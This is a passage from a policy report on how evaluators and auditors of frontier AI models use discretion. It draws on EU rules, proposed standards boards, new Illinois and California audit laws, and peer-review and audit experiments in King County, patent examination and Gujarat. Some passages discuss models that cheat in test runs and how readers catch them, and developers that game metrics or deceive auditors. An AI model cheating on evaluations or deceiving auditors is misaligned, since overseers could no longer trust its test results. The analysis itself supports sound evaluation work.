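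Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think developers could game the limit. They point out that someone could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still support the limit as one measure among several, and consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, since an outsider can at least ask why a model has such trouble with the letter Z.

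The EU has a broad requirement for the tests themselves. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary document that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign it promise tests of "high scientific and technical rigour", which means that the tests must have three qualities:

- internal validity: the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, with no flaws of method that could undermine them
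- external validity: the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test
- reproducibility: others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions

The Code suggests ways to demonstrate each of these, such as large samples or agreement between graders. A developer could follow the suggestions and still learn very little about the danger.

| Criterion | How a developer could meet it in form | What could still be missing |
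|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above an agreed limit | Change the training so that the figure gets worse | Any limit on what the model can do |
| Internal validity | Use a large sample and report close agreement between graders | Prompts good enough to bring out the model's full ability |
| External validity | List the ways in which the test differs from real use | A reason to think the result holds despite them |
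| Reproducibility | Release the code so that others get the same score | Evidence that the test measures the right ability |

Braithwaite and Braithwaite illustrate the last problem with a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which gives everyone the same wrong answer.

The Code does try to prevent weak prompting. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes its requirement for "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods", such as extra computing, better tools and further training. But a developer could try each of these for only an afternoon and still list them all in its report. Standard wording is also easy to find. In August 2025, METR published a free template for a company's safety framework, including a section on rigorous evaluations. The template is a useful starting point for a company that intends to do the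 work, but a company that doesn't could use the same wording.

The Code's definitions also let developers influence what counts as good enough. It defines "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. If those companies all settle for a weak test, that test could count as best practice. The Code often sets a higher standard, "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, but somebody has to decide how far beyond.

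One advantage of the broad requirement over the perplexity limit is that an official could reject a test that had every suggested feature but measured the wrong thing. Under the Code, readers should interpret all commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks. The official would have no such ground for objecting to a perplexity figure that met the limit. Judging tests by their purpose takes expert staff. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

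### A board that keeps revising the criteria

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent board that brings together developers, auditors, regulators and the public to set standards for AI audits and revise them as the systems change. American accounting has such a body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which routinely issues guidance when a new problem arises.

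Manheim and colleagues argue against detailed rules mainly because AI changes too quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from one underlying model to another and then gained the ability to handle images, so an audit standard written for the original product would soon have been useless. In early 2023, AutoGPT and similar programs turned models that only produced text into agents that could carry out multi-step plans, a use that no developer's internal audit had foreseen. Manheim and colleagues also warn that companies that find compliance expensive tend to go as close to a numerical limit as they can. They prefer principles, supported by minimum rules that the board can change quickly.

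An existing EU rule shows the need for revision. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the Code's drafting had assumed that the obligations would apply to between five and 15 companies. But in 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced.

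But the same experts wanted regular updates, perhaps every two years, so that companies would know what to expect, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. A two-year cycle would be too slow for the changes Manheim and colleagues describe. Faster revision would also make results harder to compare. If the board changed a test in March, evaluators would have to run both versions of the test for a while to tell whether a model tested in April was safer than one tested in February.

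A board could also fall under the influence of the companies it sets standards for. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board alone would not solve this problem. They criticise companies for trying to control their own standards, yet want those companies in the coalition that designs the board. They also leave the board's funding and structure for the coalition to decide. New York's experience with Local Law 144 suggests that software vendors would be better represented in that coalition than job applicants.

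Detailed rules also tend to multiply, as they did for American nursing homes. Consumer groups, the industry, legislators, scientists and lawyers all complained, for their own reasons, that the original standards were vague. The government responded by splitting one standard into two, and later splitting each of those into three. A board that meets all year and hears from everyone could easily do the same. To avoid this, it would need to remove criteria as readily as it added them, though few people would lobby for removals.

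### Which decisions suit rules

Rules work best where the right action hardly varies from case to case and where complying only in form still achieves most of the purpose. Logging is a good example, because an evaluator should keep the transcripts whatever the model is like, anyone can see if they are missing, and a log kept grudgingly is still nearly as useful. The Code accordingly sets numerical minimums, requiring developers to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years and technical documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

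Disclosure is also well suited to rules, for similar reasons and because developers and evaluators may both prefer not to disclose. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers still exercise some judgment, because each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, and a slow investigation delays that moment. Manheim and colleagues would also require publication of the confidentiality agreements between developers and auditors, so that readers know what an auditor is not allowed to say.

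A broad standard for conflicts of interest would often leave evaluators to decide whether they have one, as New York's auditors did when they decided for themselves what "independent" meant. The Code is more specific, requiring that an independent external evaluator have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. But it doesn't settle whether an evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model is operationally dependent on it. A ban on accepting money from a developer in the two years before a review would cover fewer conflicts, but it wouldn't depend on the evaluator's judgment.

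Evaluators need judgment to decide on a threat model, an account of who might cause harm with a system, by what means and with what resources. For security against outside attackers, the Code specifies about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A shared assumption makes it easier to compare companies' defences. But if AI agents let two people do the work of ten, the assumption will understate the danger, and evaluators must be free to report that.

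The same is true of interpreting results. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Opus 4.6 would have met a rule requiring at least 15 respondents. The survey's weaknesses were its range of answers and how the company followed up with individual employees. A rule-maker could write rules against both now, but would have needed remarkable foresight to do so beforehand.

A rule can still require evaluators to explain such judgments. The Code asks developers to record their key decisions and why they chose a particular method, and to provide that record if the AI Office asks. Australia's nursing-home inspectors had to produce their lists of evidence whenever a home appealed. Until 1990 they also had to justify each of the 31 ratings in a written report, which often ran to more than 50 pages. The government then let them group the ratings under seven objectives, and the reports shrank to about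 ten pages.

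## What makes separate evaluators agree more often?

Written reasons let an outsider check an evaluator's judgment afterward. Evaluators can also compare judgments with one another as they work. The best evidence on whether such comparison makes them agree more often comes from Seattle and King County, where the checklist had made no appreciable difference to food inspectors' citations.

### The King County experiment

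The county's health department inspects about 11,000 food businesses. In 2013, residents gathered 2,000 signatures asking for a better rating system that customers could see before buying a meal. A rating in the window would make inconsistent inspections more damaging, and the department already had complaints about inconsistency. According to the Healthy Food Policy Project, some came from minority-owned restaurants. The owner of a fast-food chain said his branches got very different scores although they all followed the same safety procedures.

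Becky Elias, who managed the food programme, approached Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University. She told Stanford Lawyer, the law school's magazine, that inspectors mostly work alone. Restaurant staff often tell them that the last inspector did things differently, she said, which can make inspectors doubt one another. She and Ho decided to test peer review, in which two inspectors judge the same site separately and then compare their findings.

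In the trial described in *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho 2017), researchers randomly assigned half of the food inspectors to peer review, while the other half worked as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the peer-review group spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The pairs visited full-service restaurants outside both inspectors' usual areas and took turns leading the inspection. Each inspector filled in a separate form, and then the two discussed their differences. The peer-review group also met every week to work through the parts of the health code that had caused the most trouble.

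The pairs disagreed in 60% of their joint inspections. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, specify what this means: the two inspectors cited major items of the health code differently, although they had seen identical conditions and agreed on the food risks. It does not mean that they disagreed on 60% of the items. Suppose a form has 20 major items, and two inspectors agree on each one with a probability of 95.5%. If the items are independent, the chance that they agree on all 20 is

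0.955²⁰ ≈ 0.40,

so 60% of inspections would contain at least one difference.

The figure is also of little use for judging agreement on the most serious decision, whether to close a restaurant, because inspectors do this in only about 1% of inspections. Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016), the department's own account, stresses that the inspectors were all dealing with the hazards they saw but recorded them differently. This is somewhat reassuring for diners, but a rating based on those records would still depend on who did the inspection.

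Ho attributes the differences to how inspectors judged the size of a risk and applied the code to particular circumstances. The federal model food code is nearly 800 pages long. In one Seattle restaurant, two inspectors watched staff prepare Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and could not agree whether it was a violation.

### What peer review changed

Ho measured the effect by comparing more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out independently. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17–19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the group's members became more alike in how readily they cited them.

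Inspectors can record more violations overall while differing less from one another. Suppose three inspectors average two, four and six violations per visit. If the most lenient starts recording four, the total rises 17%, from 12 to 14, and the gap between the strictest and the most lenient falls from four to two.

Ho makes a more cautious claim about consistency than about the number of violations, writing only that peer review "appeared to decrease variability across inspectors". Substantial differences remained. Inspectors in the peer-review group both went on joint visits and attended weekly training, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. An institute that copied only the joint visits might get a smaller effect.

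*Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) says that the trial made inspections more accurate as well as more consistent. That is plausible, but the trial counted the violations inspectors recorded, and a higher count is more accurate only if the extra violations were real. In the example above, the gap would have narrowed just as much if the strictest inspector had dropped from six violations to four.

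The best reason to believe the extra violations were real is what inspectors learned from one another. Ray Solis, an inspector for 18 years, routinely asked deli managers to take apart their meat slicers. A year earlier, the dirty inside of a slicer that looked spotless had contributed to a salmonella outbreak at several venues. Three colleagues noted what they had learned from Solis. An inspector who picks up this habit will find contamination he would previously have missed.

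Staff also liked the process more than managers had feared. One inspector had described an earlier attempt at standardisation as "torture", but under peer review staff began to ask each other questions. The department made peer review permanent for all food inspectors, once a month or once every two months. *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias, 2017) reports that time for standardisation and quality assurance doubled from 48 to 96 hours a year per inspector. Total time for staff development rose from 145 to 189 hours, or from 7% to 9% of working time. Extending peer review to everyone was fair to the staff, but it ended the comparison between the two groups, so the trial cannot show whether the effect lasts for years.

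### Adjusting for the differences that remain

The county introduced its restaurant ratings in January 2017 and designed them to account for remaining differences between inspectors. The ratings use only critical violations, the ones most directly linked to illness, because inspectors cite these much more reliably than minor ones (Ashwood, Elias and Ho, 2021, *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*). Each rating averages up to four inspections and compares a restaurant with others in the same ZIP code. Since one inspector usually covers a given area, a strict inspector lowers every score there without changing how the restaurants rank.

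With this adjustment, the best restaurants in a district will get good ratings even if that district's restaurants really are dirtier. AI evaluators could make a similar adjustment when they rank models, but not when they judge a model against an absolute threshold.

Ho and Elias report that inspectors cited fewer critical violations once their findings appeared in restaurant windows. A separate team of contractors, who observed kitchens without giving the owners a report, found no appreciable change in the risks, so the inspectors had probably become more reluctant to record what they saw. An institute that trains its evaluators to agree may therefore lose some of the benefit once their verdicts have public consequences.

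### Guidance that marks the limits of discretion

The department learned from the joint inspections which parts of the code its staff disagreed on. It wrote standards for violations that were both common and inconsistently scored, and trained inspectors to apply them.

Elias gives the example of a rule that lets restaurants keep food at room temperature for up to four hours. The guidance breaks the rule into five conditions and specifies how much discretion the inspector has on each.

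| Condition | What the inspector may decide |
|---|---|
| The food is a working supply, or is ready to eat and for immediate consumption | Nothing |
| The restaurant has written procedures | How much detail they need |
| The food started at 41°F (cold) or 135°F (hot) | How to verify the temperature |
| Staff have marked the food | What kind of marking is acceptable |
| Staff serve the food or throw it away within four hours | Nothing |

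Inspectors then practised on short cases. In one, a restaurant keeps chicken in a hot case at 120°F and says it is using the four-hour rule, but has no written procedures, no record of the starting temperature and no discard time on the food. The inspector has no discretion and must record a violation. In another, staff mark cooked meat with a discard time and handle it correctly, but the manager cannot find the written procedures. If this is the first time inspectors have found the restaurant using the rule, they may mark it as compliant, note that it needs written procedures by the next inspection, and follow up then.

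Both restaurants lack the same document, so a yes-or-no question about it would give the same result for both. The guidance lets inspectors distinguish a restaurant that follows the rule without the paperwork from one that shows no sign of following it. It also specifies where inspectors may differ, which makes it easier to see when one has gone beyond the permitted range.

### Peer review as a way to revise rules

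The idea for the trial came from Charles Sabel and William Simon, law professors at Columbia University. Peer review is central to their theory of "democratic experimentalism". In this theory, an organisation gives front-line staff a norm to start from and lets them depart from it when it doesn't fit the case, as long as they explain why to their peers. If the peers accept the explanation, the organisation changes the norm so that everyone can use the improvement; otherwise the norm stands. Ho and Sherman summarise the aim as fidelity to goals as well as to rules.

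The Chicago inspector who excused the shared toilet could only warn the managers that a colleague might cite them. Under Sabel and Simon's approach, he would have taken the case to his colleagues. If they had agreed with him, they could have written an exception for residents who cannot use the toilet, and the next inspector would have applied it.

Courts ordered child-welfare services in Alabama and Utah to adopt a form of peer review, in which teams examine samples of case files and give caseworkers feedback. Sabel and Simon studied these services and argue that the reviews help staff reach a shared understanding of how the law applies to different families. Federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn also met weekly in the 1960s to discuss sentences. One of them, Theodore Levin, reported that the meetings affected the sentence in a third of cases. These examples show that professionals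 will change their minds after talking to peers, but neither is a controlled test of whether their decisions improved.

Peers may also hear things that supervisors do not, and supervisors cannot spread a good departure from the norm if they never learn of it. Ho and Sherman describe a private-sector experiment which suggested that workers under direct observation followed the official procedures and concealed more productive techniques from their supervisors.

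A weakness of the approach is that a norm comes up for review only when somebody departs from it, so a bad norm that everyone follows may never be reviewed. AISI's staff used to leave internet access on by default in their hacking tests, and nobody had to explain why. They must now justify turning it on, which gives colleagues a chance to question the riskier setting each time.

### Outside scientists and patent examiners

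Judging a patent application resembles evaluating AI more than inspecting a kitchen does, because it requires scientific judgment about something new. An American patent examiner must decide whether an invention is novel and not obvious, and must grant the patent unless there is a legal ground to refuse. Examiners have an average of 19 hours for each application, and many have little experience in the invention's field. Applicants' chances depend heavily on which examiner they get.

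Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, tested whether outside experts could help patent examiners. Over three years, 336 prominent scientists agreed to comment on randomly chosen pending patent applications. The researchers edited the comments to meet the patent office's requirements and submitted them. Examiners who received comments searched more, cited more scientific literature, and were less likely to grant the patent in the first round.

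The effects were much weaker than earlier writers had predicted, and the costs were much higher. Much of the cost came from turning the scientists' comments into something an examiner could legally use. The results cover examiners' effort and first decisions, not whether two examiners would agree more often or whether the extra refusals were right. Applicants can also answer a refusal with arguments or amendments, for any number of rounds, so a lower initial grant rate may not mean fewer patents in the end.

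Both trials were called peer review, but they tested different things. King County's inspectors did the same job, saw the same kitchen and talked afterwards. In the patent trial, the scientists did a different job from the examiners, and advice went only from the scientists to the examiners. A testing institute that asks outside virologists to comment on a model's answers would be closer to the patent trial. It could avoid some of the expense by telling the virologists beforehand exactly which judgments it needs and in what form.

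### Agreement without accuracy

Evaluators who talk to one another may come to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs, and each of two readers catches 80% of the cheating. If they read in different ways and their mistakes are independent, they both catch 64 cases, both miss four, and disagree on the other 32. They agree only 68% of the time, but together they find 96 of the 100 cases. If they instead train together until they look for exactly the same signs, and each still catches 80 cases, they catch the same 80. They then agree every time, but together they miss 20 cases instead of four.

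Training like the kind Solis gave his colleagues avoids this because it helps each person detect more, whereas some training only teaches people to give the same answer. An institute can tell the two apart by planting transcripts in which it already knows whether the model cheated. If the readers agree more often after training but catch no more of the planted cases, their answers have become more uniform but not more accurate.

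Scientific peer review has the same two problems. Aczel et al. (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, treat reviewers' frequent disagreement and doubts about whether they catch major errors as separate weaknesses. Boudreau, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, concludes that experiments on peer review show changes in behaviour more clearly than improvements in judgment. He also finds that reviewers seem better at filtering out weak work than at ranking strong work. If the same is true of AI evaluators, a second reader will be more useful for catching a badly flawed test than for deciding which of two careful tests to believe.

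Some disagreement may be worth keeping. *Does peer review identify the best papers?* cites an earlier simulation in which subjective judgment helped stop reviewers from following one another to a false conclusion. In any comparison, it therefore matters whether evaluators record their judgments before or after discussing them. King County's inspectors completed their forms before they discussed them, so the department had a record of what each had thought alone.

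### Comparing AI testing institutes

The international network of government institutes is best placed to make such comparisons because its members have already run three joint testing exercises. AISI explains that the network's guidance separates how evaluators generate a model's outputs, including the settings they use, from how they analyse those outputs, including the scoring criteria.

Two institutes can use this distinction to find out why their results differ. Each runs the model on the same tasks, then grades both its own transcripts and the other's. Suppose they get these invented success rates:

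| | Graded by institute A | Graded by institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from institute A | 40% | 34% |
| Transcripts from institute B | 52% | 46% |

If each institute published only its own result, readers would see 40% and 46%, a modest gap of six points. The full table shows two differences that partly cancel out. The model scores 12 points higher when Institute B runs the test, whoever grades it, perhaps because B uses better prompts. But B also grades six points more strictly. An agreement on scoring criteria alone would remove the grading difference and double the gap between the published results to 12 points.

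If the institutes agree on every choice before a joint exercise, the exercise can show that they are able to carry out the same plan, but not how much their usual verdicts depend on who does the testing. To learn that, they would have to test separately first and then compare results. This matters most for tests of agents, which involve more choices.

Fixing the plan in advance is still worthwhile within one institute. Ho and Elias call this a chief virtue of their study of restaurant ratings. Officials who had championed the ratings wanted good results, but the researchers had already committed to an analysis and could not search for a favourable one. An AI evaluator can do the same by recording the number of attempts, the treatment of faulty runs and the threshold before seeing any scores. Two evaluators with the same written plan have fewer opportunities to diverge, and a reader can see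 where either departed from it.

### How an institute could measure and reduce disagreement

Suppose an institute has several thousand transcripts of agents attempting hacking tasks, and one reader has marked each run as a genuine success or a failure. The institute draws 60 transcripts at random and gives each to a second reader, who does not see the first verdict. It rotates the pairs, as King County did, because two people who always work together may develop habits of their own. The verdicts differ on 18 transcripts, so the rate of disagreement is 18 / 60, or 30%. The 95% margin of error is

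1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 60) ≈ 0.116, or about 12 points.

The true rate for the whole collection is therefore probably between 18% and 42%. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the institute would need four times as many transcripts, 240, to halve it to about six percentage points. If each transcript takes half an hour to read, the second readings would take 120 hours instead of 30. Starting with 60 makes sense, since 18 disagreements are enough to reveal the main causes. France's institute similarly advises starting with light tests in general and going deeper if they show a signal.

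The calculation assumes that the transcripts are independent. If the 60 came from ten attempts at each of six tasks, one ambiguous task could produce ten disagreements, and the real margin would be wider.

The institute should also check whether one group of readers accepts more of the disputed runs than the other. Suppose both groups count 21 of the 60 runs as successes. If the first group alone accepts 14 of the disputed runs and the second alone accepts the other four, the first score is 35/60 (58%) and the second is 25/60 (42%). With a threshold of 50%, these scores lead to opposite conclusions about the model. If each group alone had accepted nine, the scores would have been identical, and comparing only the totals would have hidden the 18 disagreements.

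Next, the readers meet, explain their verdicts and sort the disagreements by cause. They might find the following:

| Cause | Number | What the institute does |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria do not cover the case, such as a model that read about the task online | 8 | Decides what counts as a success |
| Readers want different amounts of proof that the model cheated | 5 | Describes what is enough, with an example on each side of the line |
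| One reader overlooked a step | 4 | Lists the parts of a transcript that everyone must check |
| One reader entered the wrong verdict | 1 | Corrects it and changes the form if the mistake is easy to repeat |

The institute then writes a short ruling for each cause and, like King County, can specify what remains open. For the first cause, the ruling might allow a model to consult general documentation, as a human analyst would, but fail a run if the model used a published solution to the same task. The reader may decide whether a page is close enough to the task to count as a solution, and must quote the passage they based that decision on. If a reader thinks the ruling is wrong for a new case, they explain why, and the group decides whether to change the ruling.

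A new ruling can also affect transcripts on which both readers had agreed, and the thousands that only one person has read. The institute has to find and rescore the affected transcripts, or its published result will mix two definitions of success.

Finally, the institute measures again with 60 new transcripts drawn in the same way, because readers would remember the old ones. At least some of the readers should be people who did not attend the discussion. If they agree with one another as often as those who did, the written rulings are enough without the discussion. Suppose the verdicts now differ on nine transcripts, or 15%, down from 30%. The margin of error on that 15-point improvement is almost 15 points, so chance could account for nearly all of it. With 240 transcripts in each round and the same rates, the margin would be about seven points, and the institute could be confident of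 a real improvement.

Some disagreements will remain after several rounds because the readers hold different views about what the test should measure. Another ruling would only impose one of those views. The institute can instead publish the score under each interpretation, as METR did when it gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

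## Who checks the evaluators?

An institute can compare its readers' verdicts, but it decides whether to do so and whether to publish the results. The public, or a company that receives a bad verdict, may want controls that the evaluator cannot switch off. In *Discretionary Justice*, Kenneth Culp Davis argued that governments should remove unnecessary discretion and control the rest in three ways. They can confine it by limiting what an official may decide. They can structure it by governing how the official decides within those limits, mainly through openness and published reasons. They can also check it by having someone else review the decision.

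Evaluators may have discretion over how to score runs in which a model cheated. A rule against counting those runs as successes would confine that discretion. A requirement to publish the number of such runs and explain the scoring would structure it. A second team that rescored the runs and could correct the published figure would check it.

### The new laws

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, covers companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year.

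California enacted two related laws in September 2026. The first, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies do not have to hire one. The second, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone must register before selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law.

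Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a company's AI model to check compliance when the company's documents leave it in doubt, or to investigate a serious risk. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice also promise to have outside evaluators test their most advanced models.

| Provision | Who chooses the auditor | What criteria apply | What becomes public | Who can challenge what |
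|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | The developer | The Act's duties, including the developer's own safety framework | A summary and a redacted report | The audit section gives nobody a way to contest the verdict |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | Standards that the state identifies | The state's criteria, but not necessarily the audit | Either side in a lawsuit can dispute the audit's value |
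| California AB 1405 | The client | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The auditor's registration details | Anyone can report misconduct, and the auditor can contest removal from the register |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, which can use its own staff or independent experts | The Act's duties and the model's serious risks | No automatic publication of the evaluation | The developer can respond before a fine and appeal to the EU's courts |
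| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Expertise, security and independence | A summary of the developer's report, if needed to assess or reduce risks | The Code has no appeal against an evaluator's finding |

### Limits on auditors and their verdicts

Most of the American limits concern who may audit. In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses the following year's auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the work still has a reason to be lenient.

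AB 1405 has more detailed rules. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, which would stop the New York practice of advising a company and then auditing the result. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the subject of the audit. Earlier drafts, which CalMatters reproduces, would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

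These rules do little to limit what an auditor can conclude. The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act and describe any "material deviations". Suppose a company's safety framework promises to test a model's hacking skill before every major release. The company upgrades a model without calling the upgrade major, tests it a week after release and finds nothing alarming. One auditor could treat this as a trivial delay and another as a material breach, and the Act would support either reading.

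The developer also writes much of what the auditor checks. It must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but it sets those thresholds itself. A company that promises less will find it easier to comply. Like the Illinois law, California's earlier law on frontier AI lets companies design their own practices, and it lets government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy. This is a reasonable way to begin when nobody knows the right thresholds, but a clean audit under such a law means only that the company followed its own framework.

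The Commission's evaluators would have more discretion than an Illinois auditor because the Commission can investigate the risk as well as the paperwork. They could conclude that a company followed its framework and that the model was dangerous anyway, but they would need expertise to defend that conclusion.

A legislature can also limit the legal effect of an auditor's verdict. The first AI version of SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified its model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant in court but does not settle the case. The change matters because a certificate that protects a company from lawsuits would be worth far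 more to it than an ordinary audit, and the most lenient certifier would attract the most customers.

### Reasons and openness

Illinois's law has the strongest publication rule of the four. The auditor's report must include the method, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, the people who took part and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary and "appropriate redactions". The developer must also explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

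California's register will describe each auditor's standard procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Each audit report must disclose its limitations, such as evidence the auditor could not get. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client, so customers and researchers may never see those limitations.

Companies have good reasons to withhold trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but secrecy makes the auditor's judgment harder to test. An Illinois developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. If someone disputes the verdict years later, the auditor may have to defend it from memory. Auditors registered in California must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, so an auditor who used one visit for both states' audits could face conflicting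 demands.

Even Illinois officials may see only part of the report, because the Act gives them access "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so investigators could compare the verdict with the evidence after an accident.

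A more modest proposal is to publish the circumstances of each test, even when the findings must stay secret. In 2025, Leon Staufer, Stephen Casper and their co-authors proposed "audit cards", a standard summary to accompany an evaluation. Each card would cover the auditor's identity, access and resources, the evaluation's scope and methods, the integrity of the process, and any review of the work. They found that most existing evaluation reports left out important information, such as conflicts of interest and the evaluator's type of access.

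For example, two reports might conclude that a model cannot carry out a complex cyberattack. The first report's card shows that the evaluator had three days, used the public product with its safeguards on and let the developer edit the draft. The second report's card shows that the evaluator worked on an unfiltered model for six weeks and that the developer had no right to approve the report. Neither card discloses a dangerous technique, but comparing them gives a reader good reason to trust the second report more. A bad evaluator could still fill in every box truthfully and misjudge the results.

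*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, and the highest involves continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the model is. A company could easily pass a level 1 audit, yet a level 3 audit might find problems that the first auditor had no way to see.

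A shared scale of audit thoroughness would make it harder to present a brief review as an extensive one. It would also help a government ask for the right amount of work, since a model used to summarise emails needs less scrutiny than one that can attack power stations. But somebody has to decide which level an audit reached. If auditors grade their own thoroughness, they will have the same discretion over the grade as they have over the verdict.

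### Who can overturn a verdict?

The laws offer few ways to challenge an evaluator's conclusion. The Illinois attorney general can sue a developer for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For the smallest company that the audit requirement covers, $1 million is 0.2% of its $500 million annual revenue. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the bill gave private citizens no right to sue under it. A researcher who thinks an auditor was too lenient can complain publicly but cannot make anyone reopen the audit.

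California's procedures concern the auditor's conduct. Anyone can report misconduct, employees who report their own firm are protected, and the state can remove a firm from the register after giving it a chance to respond. These measures can help with an auditor who hid a conflict of interest or invented a result, but they do little about one who honestly chose the more lenient of two permissible readings, because that auditor has broken no rule.

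EU law protects developers best, since a developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before a fine and then go to court. People who think the Commission has overlooked a danger have less recourse. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission an alert about a model, which may lead to an evaluation, but the Commission still decides whether to act.

This asymmetry is common in regulation. A company that receives a harsh verdict has money and a strong reason to contest it, while the people who might suffer from a lenient one often do not know about it. If only harsh verdicts face a challenge, evaluators will learn to be careful mainly about those. Random review avoids this problem because it includes some verdicts that nobody has complained about. Researchers have tested such a system in Gujarat.

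### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a new way of organising private pollution audits in Gujarat, India, alongside the inspection experiment there. Since 1996, the state's courts had required factories with high pollution potential to have an annual audit. The factories in the study hired and paid private firms, which visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator.

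The auditors already faced strict rules on paper. Teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet regulators, auditors and factory managers all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

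The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 eligible plants under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
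- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low.

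Under the new system, in which the researchers assigned and paid the auditors, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new one. Their staff and training were the same under both, so the difference came from the terms they worked under.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with the fall concentrated among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases in which pollution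 exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases just above the limit, so moderate polluters had little to fear from an honest report.

The size of the average reduction is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking over a longer period.

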